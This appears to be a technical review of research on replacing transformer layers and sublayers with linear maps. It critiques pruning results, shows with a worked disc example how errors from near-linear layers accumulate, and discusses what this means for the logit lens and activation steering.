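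In four of the eight cases, ReplaceMe did worse than deletion. Deletion is the special case *T* = *I* of ReplaceMe's linear map, so the fitted map's squared error on the calibration text can't be higher than deletion's. Either the fit didn't carry over to new text, or a smaller error in the hidden states led to worse answers.

Bahri and colleagues attribute the failures to layers whose updates are too nonlinear or depend too much on other tokens. To support this, they removed random layers from Qwen2 1.5B, and the correction lowered accuracy from 38.2% to 36.1%. Both values are so close to chance that the drop is weak evidence about the layers. Measuring the update linearity of the layers removed from Vicuna would be a more direct test.

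### Replacing only attention or only the MLP

A matrix can also replace a single sublayer. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) mainly replaces attention. The replacement uses only the current token, so the model no longer has to store that layer's keys and values for earlier tokens.

They rank the attention sublayers with canonical correlation analysis. This method finds pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, along which the two are most strongly correlated. With ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on for these correlations, Erdogan and colleagues prove that the unexplained share of variance is at most

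$$\sum_i(1-\rho_i^2)$$

This bound is very loose. If all 4,096 correlations were 0.99, the bound would be about 82, though the unexplained share can't exceed 1. The bound can still rank layers, but it counts every direction equally, regardless of its variance. The exact unexplained share can be computed from the same covariance matrices, so comparing the two rankings would take little extra computation.

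They also tested Mistral 7B with the same numbers of components deleted. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, and the full model scores 70.2.

| Components removed, out of 32 | Deletion | Linear replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 attention sublayers | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 attention sublayers | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| 4 whole layers | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| 8 whole layers | 56.2 | 59.4 |
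| 12 whole layers | 37.3 | 49.4 |

Replacing eight attention sublayers with linear maps scores only 0.6 points higher than deleting sublayers, because the model performs almost as well without those eight. The maps help more once deletion starts to reduce performance. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of components, since the deletion method selects them by its own criterion. At 16 attention sublayers, more than half of the gain comes from BoolQ alone, where deletion had reduced accuracy to 50%.

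In *From Layers to Submodules*, Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026) replace attention and MLP sublayers separately, at whatever depths their criteria select. They use a matrix of rank 256 for attention and one of rank up to 4,096 for MLPs, because they find MLPs harder to approximate. On ten models with 25% of the sublayers removed, their method kept 84.6% of the original accuracy and multiplied perplexity by 2.4. Among two versions of ReplaceMe and two of the trained nonlinear replacement, the most accuracy kept was 81.6% and the smallest increase in perplexity was a factor of 4.3.

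Every method had 8,000 calibration samples in this comparison, so it is fairer to ReplaceMe than the one with 256 samples. However, the resulting models differ in size. In a 32-layer model of width 4,096, the linear maps for eight attention sublayers and eight MLPs would add back about 168 million parameters, roughly a tenth of what the method removes, whereas ReplaceMe adds none.

Linear maps can also correct the errors caused by removing only part of an MLP. In *Olica*, He and Lin (2025) remove some of the MLP's hidden neurons and fit a low-rank matrix to the difference between the old and new outputs. They apply this correction only to the MLPs whose errors a linear map can recover well, because perplexity stopped falling once they had corrected enough MLPs.

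### Making GPT-2 Medium's MLPs linear one after another

Balogh (March 2026) also replaced several MLPs in succession in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. He started with the MLP in the thirteenth layer and worked outwards. He fitted a linear map to replace each MLP, froze the map, and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps before moving to the next MLP. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text after each round of training.

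| MLPs replaced | Perplexity | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.17 | – |
| 1 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 3 | 25.13 | −7.5% |
| 4 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
| 6 | 28.47 | +4.8% |
| 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

Balogh concludes that five MLPs can be replaced with linear maps without hurting performance, which would remove about 37 million of the model's 345 million parameters. He calls the nonlinear MLPs in the first four of these layers "actively harmful" because perplexity fell when he replaced them.

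Balogh's own measurements suggest that the improvement came from the training instead. Without any training, replacing a single MLP in this model raised perplexity by at least 1.6%. The 8.8% drop after the first replacement must therefore come from the 50 training steps that followed. The baseline of 27.17 is for a model without that training, and Balogh reports no equally trained original for this experiment. If training alone would have lowered the original's perplexity to 24.8 or below, replacing five MLPs with linear ones raised perplexity by at least 10% compared with an equally trained original.

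Balogh replaced the MLPs in the eleventh to fourteenth layers with linear maps, then trained the model for 2,000 steps on about 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 22.98 to 27.09 after the replacement and fell to 20.64 after the training, 10.2% below the original. Further training increased the reduction to 13.5%. However, training the original model with the same compute and all its MLPs intact reduced perplexity by 14.8%, so the whole improvement can be attributed to training.

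Only the third version beat the control, with a reduction of 17.3%. It restores the original MLPs and mixes their output with the linear map's, using small trained gates to set the proportions for each input. On average, the nonlinear MLPs contribute about 36% of the mix. This suggests that a linear path next to an MLP can be useful, but it doesn't show that the MLP is harmful. Running both also takes more computation than running the MLP alone. Balogh tried this on one model and doesn't report repeated runs.

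The model with four linear MLPs also remained worse on other text. On LAMBADA, which consists of passages from fiction, its perplexity was 38.6% above the original's after 2,000 training steps. Balogh attributes this to training on Wikipedia and not to linearisation, but perplexity was already 36.7% above the original's right after the replacement, before any training. The gap fell to 23.7% after 200 steps and then grew again. Both causes therefore seem to play a part: the linear maps, which he fitted to Wikipedia text, did the initial damage, and further training on Wikipedia text undid the early recovery.

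### Tests and controls for a replacement

Whipp's single-MLP swaps showed that a replacement's fit to the hidden states poorly predicts how much it damages the model, so the finished model should be tested directly. Perplexity should be measured both on held-out text similar to the calibration text and on text unlike it. In Balogh's longer experiment, the model improved on Wikipedia but got worse on fiction, which a test on Wikipedia alone would have missed.

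Evaluations should include tasks that require the model to write, because deleting layers harms these tasks most and it is not clear that linear maps repair the damage. The average accuracies for ReplaceMe, SHIFT-LLM and the attention replacements all come from multiple-choice tests. Cunegatti and colleagues report their GSM8K results separately from their main results, partly because compression makes generative reasoning unstable. A useful test would compare full solutions written by the original model, the model with layers deleted and the model with linear replacements, using the same settings and length limit.

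If a method includes training, a model with the same layers deleted and no linear map should get the same training as a control. Bahri and colleagues ran this control with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weights. They removed the deepest quarter of the layers but kept the last one.

| Model | Deletion | Linear map | Deletion and LoRA | Linear map and LoRA |
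|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 43.7 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 49.3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 53.5 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 60.1 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map's advantage shrinks from 15.7 points to 1.1 after both versions receive the same fine-tuning. The remaining layers could learn to do most of what the map did. Linear replacement is therefore most useful when it isn't feasible to train the model afterwards.

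A claim that linear layers improve a model requires a different control, namely the original model with all its layers, trained on the same text for the same number of steps. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether a difference as small as the 1.3 percentage points between Balogh's linear version and its control could be due to chance.

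## Testing whether a stack of near-linear layers is itself near-linear

Even if one matrix reproduces each layer of a network almost perfectly, the product of these matrices can reproduce the whole network poorly. Unless the layers are exactly linear, each matrix misses a small part of its layer's output, and these errors can build up from layer to layer until they dominate the result. In the following two-dimensional example, every layer scores 0.997 and the whole stack scores 0.

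### Thirty-two small twists

Take points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 and pass them through 32 identical layers. Each layer rotates a point about the centre by an angle that depends on the point's distance *r* from the centre:

$$\text{angle}=\frac{2\pi r^4}{32}$$

A point at the edge turns by 11.25 degrees in each layer, while a point halfway out turns by only 0.7 degrees. Each layer is nonlinear, because the angle by which a matrix turns a point can't depend on the point's distance from the centre. The points stay evenly spread over the disc, so all 32 layers get the same score.

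After *k* layers, a point at radius *r* has turned by an angle *a r*⁴, where *a* = 2π*k*/32 is the rotation at the edge. Because the disc is rotationally symmetric, the best-fitting matrix rotates all points by the same angle and rescales them. Least squares weights each point by its squared distance from the centre. With these weights, the angles are spread evenly between 0 and *a*, because a thin ring at radius *r* has a weight proportional to *r*³, and *r*⁴ also grows at a rate proportional to *r*³. The best angle is therefore *a*/2.

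Let *m* be the average cosine of the difference between a point's own angle and *a*/2. Rescaling by *c* leaves an error of 1 − 2*cm* + *c*², which is smallest at *c* = *m*. The remaining error is 1 − *m*², so the score is *m*²:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac1a\int_{-a/2}^{a/2}\cos t\,dt\right)^2=\left(\frac{\sin(a/2)}{a/2}\right)^2$$

| Layers | Rotation at the edge | Best single matrix | Product of the one-layer matrices | Best single matrix if the angles were independent |
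|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.25° | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 90° | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 180° | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 360° | 0 | −0.90 | 0.90 |

After 32 layers, the points at the edge of the disc are back where they started, while those at a radius of 0.84 are on the opposite side. No single rotation fits both, and the best-fitting matrix is all zeros. The product of the 32 one-layer matrices sends every point almost to the opposite side, and its error is even larger, at nearly twice the total variance.

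Measuring a single layer would not reveal this. Its update share is 0.013 and its update linearity is 0.75, so it is more linear than the median layer in Oskin's model.

### Aligned and independent errors

For small rotations, the unexplained share is about *a*²/12. Since *a* is proportional to the number of layers, the share grows with the square of that number, so it is about 16 times as large for four layers as for one.

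The errors grow this fast because they are aligned across layers, so a point that turns further than the compromise angle in the first layer also does so in every later layer. The last column of the table shows the scores if each point instead turned by a random angle from the same range in each layer, independently of the other layers. The scores of the layers would then multiply, and the score for 32 layers would still be 0.9968³² ≈ 0.90.

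The same distinction applies to any stack of layers. If *eₗ* is the error of layer *l* and later layers pass it on unchanged, the squared size of the total error is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_l e_l\Big\rVert^2=\sum_l\lVert e_l\rVert^2+2\sum_{l<m}e_l\cdot e_m$$

If the errors are independent, the last term is zero on average, so the total grows in proportion to depth. If the errors are all equal, the total grows with the square of depth. For example, if every layer scores 0.99 and the hidden states keep the same size, independent errors would leave about 0.32 of the variance unexplained after 32 layers, while equal errors would reach that level after six.

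Errors can also cancel. If a second layer undoes a nonlinear first layer, the two together are exactly linear. Real layers amplify some errors and dampen others. The scores of individual layers therefore don't determine the score of the stack. Measuring the cosines between different layers' errors on the same tokens would show which pattern a real model is closer to.

### Building a nonlinear map from near-identity steps

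The twist illustrates a more general result. In *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions*, Bartlett, Evans and Long (2018) prove that, for any number *m*, a smooth, invertible function is exactly equal to a composition of *m* functions that get closer to the identity as *m* grows. The proof requires that the function's inverse doesn't stretch distances without limit and that the function doesn't turn space into its mirror image.

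The measure of closeness is the difference between a step's updates to two inputs, divided by the distance between those inputs. The largest such ratio, ε, shrinks at least as fast as (log *m*)/*m*, up to a constant factor. Any part of the update that is the same for all inputs doesn't affect ε.

The proof constructs the steps by zooming in. Suppose that *h* leaves the origin in place and looks like the identity very close to it. The function

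$$g_a(x)=\frac{h(ax)}{a}$$

is then nearly the identity when *a* is close to 0 and equals *h* when *a* = 1. Each step undoes *g* at one value of *a* and applies it at a slightly larger one. For the full twist, which rotates points by 2π*r*⁴, *g* rotates them by 2π*a*⁴*r*⁴. Increasing *a*⁴ in steps of 1/32 gives exactly the 32 layers above.

A small ε forces a high linearity score. The centred update can be at most ε times as large as the centred input, so the output is at least 1 − ε times as large. The identity matrix alone therefore scores at least

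$$1-\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

which is 0.99 for ε = 1/11. With enough layers, even a strongly nonlinear function can thus consist of steps that all score above 0.99.

"Enough" may be a large number, though. Bartlett and colleagues prove a bound on ε of *B* ln(2*m*)/(*m* − 1), where *B* depends on *h* and is at least 2. Even with *B* = 2, guaranteeing a score of 0.99 this way takes more than 120 layers. For the twist, 32 layers are enough, but the theorem doesn't show that this is true of every function. Nor does it show what a trained transformer computes. It shows only that a network of near-linear layers need not be near-linear itself.

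### Fits that span several layers

To test whether a real network is nearly linear over several layers, one can fit a matrix from the hidden states entering layer *l* to those leaving layer *l* + *k* − 1, score it on held-out documents, and plot the score against *k*. An unexplained share that grows in proportion to *k* suggests that the errors are independent, while one that grows with *k*² suggests that they are aligned.

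Two more curves make the plot easier to interpret. The score of the identity map shows how much of the fit comes from the copied input, and the score of the product of the one-layer matrices shows whether the separate fits compose. Fitting a small nonlinear network to the same pairs of hidden states also helps. Like the matrix, this network takes only one token's hidden state as input, so if it does much better, the matrix's error comes from nonlinearity as well as missing context.

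Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) ran the basic test in *Jump to Conclusions*, a year before the 0.99 result. They fitted a matrix between every pair of layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and a 24-layer BERT, using one random token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. They scored the matrices on 3,000 other sentences and weighted every coordinate equally, so that a few high-variance coordinates couldn't dominate the score. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 coordinates, the small fitting sample should inflate the unexplained share by about 22%.

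The fitted matrices beat the identity throughout both networks, and in BERT the identity failed completely between most layers. The skip connection alone therefore doesn't explain all the linear structure across several layers. The scores appear as heat maps without exact values, so they don't show exactly how fast the unexplained share grows with *k*.

To measure the effect on predictions, Yom Din and colleagues mapped GPT-2 XL's early hidden states straight to the final layer and compared the resulting top prediction with the full model's. The two agreed for 28 to 45% of tokens, depending on the layer, and the mapped prediction was among the full model's ten most likely tokens 62 to 82% of the time. This is impressive for one matrix replacing most of the network, but the two predictions would agree far more often if the network were nearly linear.

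They also tested whether attention or the MLPs are harder to replace with linear maps in the 24-layer GPT-2. From a given layer onwards, they replaced every sublayer of one type and kept everything else. Replacing attention did less harm, even though it cut off all further information from other tokens. In the later part of that network, missing context therefore probably accounts for less of the damage than the loss of the MLPs' nonlinearity. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because linear MLPs also disturb the attention sublayers that follow them.

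In another experiment, they alternated between real layers and linear jumps, choosing the jumps whose R² values had the largest product. This worked well when they kept up to about half of the real layers, but other schemes did better when they kept more. Multiplying the scores would be right if the errors were independent, but this result suggests it is an unreliable way to predict how well several linear jumps work together.

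*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) fits much smaller shortcuts between any two layers, with a rank of 1% of the model's width. At a width of 1,600, such a map passes on only 16 directions of the hidden state and can't copy the rest. A good fit would therefore mean that the later hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, but it wouldn't show that the layers in between are linear.

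### Dependence between layers

The damage from removing several layers together often isn't close to the sum of the damages from removing each one alone, so layers don't always contribute independently. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The model kept 94% of its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 60% on HumanEval's programming problems when the selection avoided neighbouring layers, but 40% and 8% when it allowed them. The two selections contain different layers, so adjacency may not be the only cause of the gap.

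Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure the dependence directly. Let *gᵢ*(*h*) be the update that layer *i* makes to hidden state *h*. For two adjacent layers, they compute how much the first layer changes what the second one adds:

$$\delta_{ij}(h)=g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h)$$

For longer runs of layers, they subtract everything that smaller groups of those layers can explain, leaving only the part that appears when all the layers act together. They divide the length of this remainder by the length of the last layer's update, so the result can exceed 1.

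In seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, this joint part grew during pretraining. For pairs of layers, it rose from 0.30–0.43 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.52–0.80 at the last. For runs of six layers, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. Removing the joint part raised perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same norm, in every model and for every run length from two to six. For runs of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, compared with twofold for the random vector. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B, for example 1.8-fold compared with 1.05-fold.

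These results show that the layers depend on one another, but not that the network is nonlinear, since even exactly linear layers can depend heavily on one another. If two layers add *hAᵢ* and *hAⱼ* to an input *h*, including the first changes the second's update by *hAᵢAⱼ*, which is generally not zero.

The size of the joint part is harder to explain with ordinary linear layers. If six linear layers each turned every vector by 90 degrees and shrank it to a fifth of its length before adding it to the stream, the joint part would be only about 0.0003 of the last update. To reach the measured values, linear layers would have to respond far more strongly to what earlier layers write than to other vectors, and training could align them in this way. Comparing the joint part computed from the fitted matrices with that of the real layers would show how much of the dependence is nonlinear.

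### Replacing one layer and then five

*Variance Is Not Importance*, a preprint that Samuel Salfati of the company fraQtl AI Research released in April 2026, describes what happens when linear replacements accumulate. For each layer of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Salfati fitted a linear map from the layer's input to its update by ridge regression. In Mistral, the fit improved with depth:

| Layer of Mistral 7B | R² for the update |
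|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.58 |
| 26 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 0.93 |

He interprets this as a division of labour in which early layers construct features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly.

He then replaced Mistral's last layer with a linear map of rank 773, which has 6.3 million parameters instead of 218 million. This raised perplexity on held-out text by 1.71. Removing only that layer's MLP raised it by 3.05, and replacing the MLP's output with its average raised it by 4.51. The linear map's output therefore includes useful information that varies from token to token.

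When Salfati replaced five layers one after another, perplexity rose by 151, whereas five increases of 1.71 would total less than 9. He says this happened because the skip connections carry every error forward and because each replacement changes the inputs that later layers receive. As evidence for the second reason, he reports that R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the five replacements.

That fall is ambiguous because the preprint doesn't say which model or which layers he used. In GPT-2, where he reports an R² of about 0.95 at every depth, it would suggest that the inputs had changed. In Mistral, even the intact 26th layer has an R² of only 0.64, so working backwards from the last layer could produce a similar fall without any change in the inputs. Bahri and colleagues also found that refitting each map after inserting the earlier ones made almost no difference in Llama 3.1 8B. The rise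 of 151 is strong evidence that a good one-layer result doesn't carry over to five layers, but it doesn't show why.

### How reliable the fits are

Salfati fitted the maps on 8,192 tokens of WikiText-2. He describes only the perplexity measurements as held out, and the R² values appear to come from the tokens used for the fit. With 4,096 coordinates, an unpenalised fit would give an R² of about 0.5 on pure noise.

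But the first layer scores 0.17, well below that level. Repeated tokens lower the baseline there, because Mistral's first layer receives the same hidden state for every occurrence of a token. If the text contained 2,000 distinct tokens, the baseline would be about 0.24, still above 0.17. So the ridge penalty was probably strong, or Salfati computed the scores on other data after all. He doesn't give the penalty's strength.

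A strong regularization penalty could produce part of the trend with depth. It shrinks the fit most where the inputs vary least, and hidden states usually grow with depth. If the same penalty was used at every layer, the early layers would look less linear than they are. Repeating the fits with more text and choosing the penalty for each layer on held-out data would test this.

GPT-2's uniform 0.95 instead reflects a ceiling set by the method. To save parameters, Salfati's maps predict only the strongest directions of the update, enough to cover 95% of its variance, so no fit can score much higher than that. The 0.95 also can't be a separate measurement for each layer listed, since the table includes GPT-2 values for the 16th, 26th and 32nd layers and the model has only twelve. Whipp's R² values for GPT-2's MLPs ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, so predicting only a few strong directions may well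 hide large differences between the layers.

The result for Mistral's last layer is more convincing. The layer's update needs 773 directions to cover 95% of the variance, so a handful of outlier coordinates can't account for the whole score of 0.93. Perplexity also rises only slightly on held-out text, which shows that the map works on new data.

### Small errors in the wrong directions

Salfati's title refers to another experiment, in which he kept only the directions of GPT-2's hidden states with the most variance. After the fourth layer, two of the 768 directions hold 90% of it. He applied the restriction in the fourth to ninth layers:

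| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding 0.1% of the variance tripled perplexity. A matrix with a high linearity score can therefore still lose information that later layers use, even before errors from several matrices accumulate.

In Mistral, he compared the 128 directions with the most variance in the middle of the network with the 128 that best predict the last layer's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of that size among 4,096 directions would overlap by about 3% if one measures overlap by squared length, so one can learn almost nothing from variance about which directions are predictive.

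Salfati never removes the high-variance directions while keeping the rest, so the experiments don't show that those directions are unimportant. He also adds a little noise along each direction and finds the model about equally sensitive to all of them. He defines importance as variance times sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is equal, his definition makes importance just as concentrated as variance. The perplexities are better evidence that low-variance directions matter.

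### A sum of updates need not be a linear function

Researchers often call the residual stream linear because it is a sum of everything the layers have added. Hewitt objects in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, by asking what it is linear with respect to.

The hidden state is linear in the sublayers' contributions, each with a weight of 1, but those contributions depend nonlinearly on earlier hidden states. Adding a vector *v* to the stream at one layer therefore changes a later hidden state by *v* plus any resulting changes in the contributions of the layers in between. Writing the hidden state as a sum gives no general rule for predicting those changes.

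Hewitt adds that a network without skip connections can be written as the same kind of sum, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on all earlier outputs. If being a weighted sum of contributions made a network linear, every network would be linear.

He also argues that an MLP's contribution isn't linear even in its own internal activations, because normalisation follows the last matrix. Only some models use this order. GPT-2 and Llama normalise before the MLP, so the MLP's last step is linear in the activations, though its contribution is still a nonlinear function of the hidden state. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that even a term that is linear in the normalised input can be nonlinear in the original input, and then it can't simply merge with the skip connection.

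The argument matters for two common ways of studying language models. The logit lens applies a model's final prediction step to an intermediate hidden state, to see which token the model favours at that depth. This treats the remaining layers as the identity. Salfati's early-exit experiments in Mistral 7B show how rough the approximation is. He compared the predictions at intermediate layers with the full model's, first with the original prediction step and then with one he had trained for that layer:

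| Computation still to come | Agreement, original step | Agreement, trained step |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 28% | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 16% | 33.7% | 49.4% |

The trained steps consist of a normalisation and a matrix. They agree with the full model more often than the logit lens does, so the intermediate states contain information that the logit lens misses. But with only 16% of the computation left, they disagree with the full model about half the time. More training data raised the agreement to between 35 and 53% across three models. Part of the remaining gap may come from the training target, which was the next token in the text rather than the full model's prediction.

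The second method is steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. If the later layers were linear, doubling the vector would double its effect, and the effects of two vectors would add. Normalisation alone prevents this. For example, adding (0, 10) to the hidden state (10, 0) and dividing by the length gives a second coordinate of 0.71, while adding (0, 20) gives only 0.89. Results for one vector at one strength are therefore a poor guide to other strengths and combinations.

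### One map for all inputs or one for each input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports a linear system that reproduces a whole language model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. The system is different for every text, so this result doesn't contradict those above.

Golden runs a text through the model and freezes the nonlinear factors at the values they take there: the scale in each normalisation, the attention weights and the gates in the activation functions. Everything that remains is multiplication by matrices and addition. This gives one matrix for each token, and the final hidden state is the sum

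$$y^*=\sum_i J_i(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

where *xᵢ*\* is the embedding of token *i* and each matrix depends on the entire text *x*\*.

The Swish activation function shows what freezing does. It multiplies a number *x* by a gate between 0 and 1, which is 0.88 at *x* = 2. Freezing the gate at that value turns the function into 0.88*x*, which gives the correct value, 1.76, at *x* = 2, but gives 2.64 instead of 2.86 at *x* = 3. The frozen version also has the wrong slope at *x* = 2, 0.88 instead of 1.09, so it doesn't correctly predict the effect of even a small change. Golden says the full system likewise holds only at the given text, not in its neighbourhood.

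For any function and any nonzero input, some matrix maps that input to the correct output, so the small error doesn't measure how linear the model is. In the disc example, rotating each point by an angle chosen for that point reproduces its final position exactly, yet the best single matrix for all the points scores 0.

The matrices are still useful for interpretation because Golden derives them from the model's own operations. Given the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Its matrices rely on very few directions, and the strongest correspond to words such as "most" and "one".

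The Jacobian lens falls between using a separate map for each input and using one map for all inputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the lens measures how an internal activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts.

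The average effect of small movements can differ from the best linear fit. After all 32 twists, the matrices describing the effect of small movements average to the identity over the disc, because the points at the edge have made a full turn, but the matrix that best maps the starting points to their final positions is zero. An averaged lens can therefore show which outputs an activation tends to promote, but this doesn't imply that one matrix could replace the layers in between.

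### Why adding vectors often works anyway

Razzhigaev and colleagues claim less than their title suggests, since they warn that seemingly linear blocks can combine into something nonlinear. They suggest that the cumulative effect of linear transformations might encode complex nonlinear representations. Nearly linear transformations can do this, as the twists show, but exactly linear ones can't.

There is also evidence of useful linearity over several layers. Yom Din and colleagues' matrices predicted distant hidden states much better than the identity did, and Bahri and colleagues recovered a good deal of accuracy by replacing eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B with affine maps. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the residual stream often changes high-level behaviour in the intended way, but he objects to treating the architecture as the reason to expect this.

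Skip connections probably help in practice. They carry an added vector to the last layer unless later layers cancel it, and the scores for the next token are a linear function of the normalised final state. Hewitt suggests that this path makes it easier for training to find functions that use additive information. Any smooth function also responds roughly linearly to small changes in its input, although the matrix describing the response differs from input to input. Aubry and colleagues found that the leading directions of these matrices align across tokens in trained models, which could explain why one vector can have a similar effect in many contexts.

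Steering also has a more modest goal than linear replacement. A politeness vector only has to make a model's answers more polite, and researchers can try several strengths and keep the best. A linear replacement has to reproduce the hidden state closely enough for every later layer to work normally. Researchers can test how far the linear description of steering holds by adding the same vector at several strengths on many texts and finding the strength at which the change in a later hidden state stops growing in proportion.
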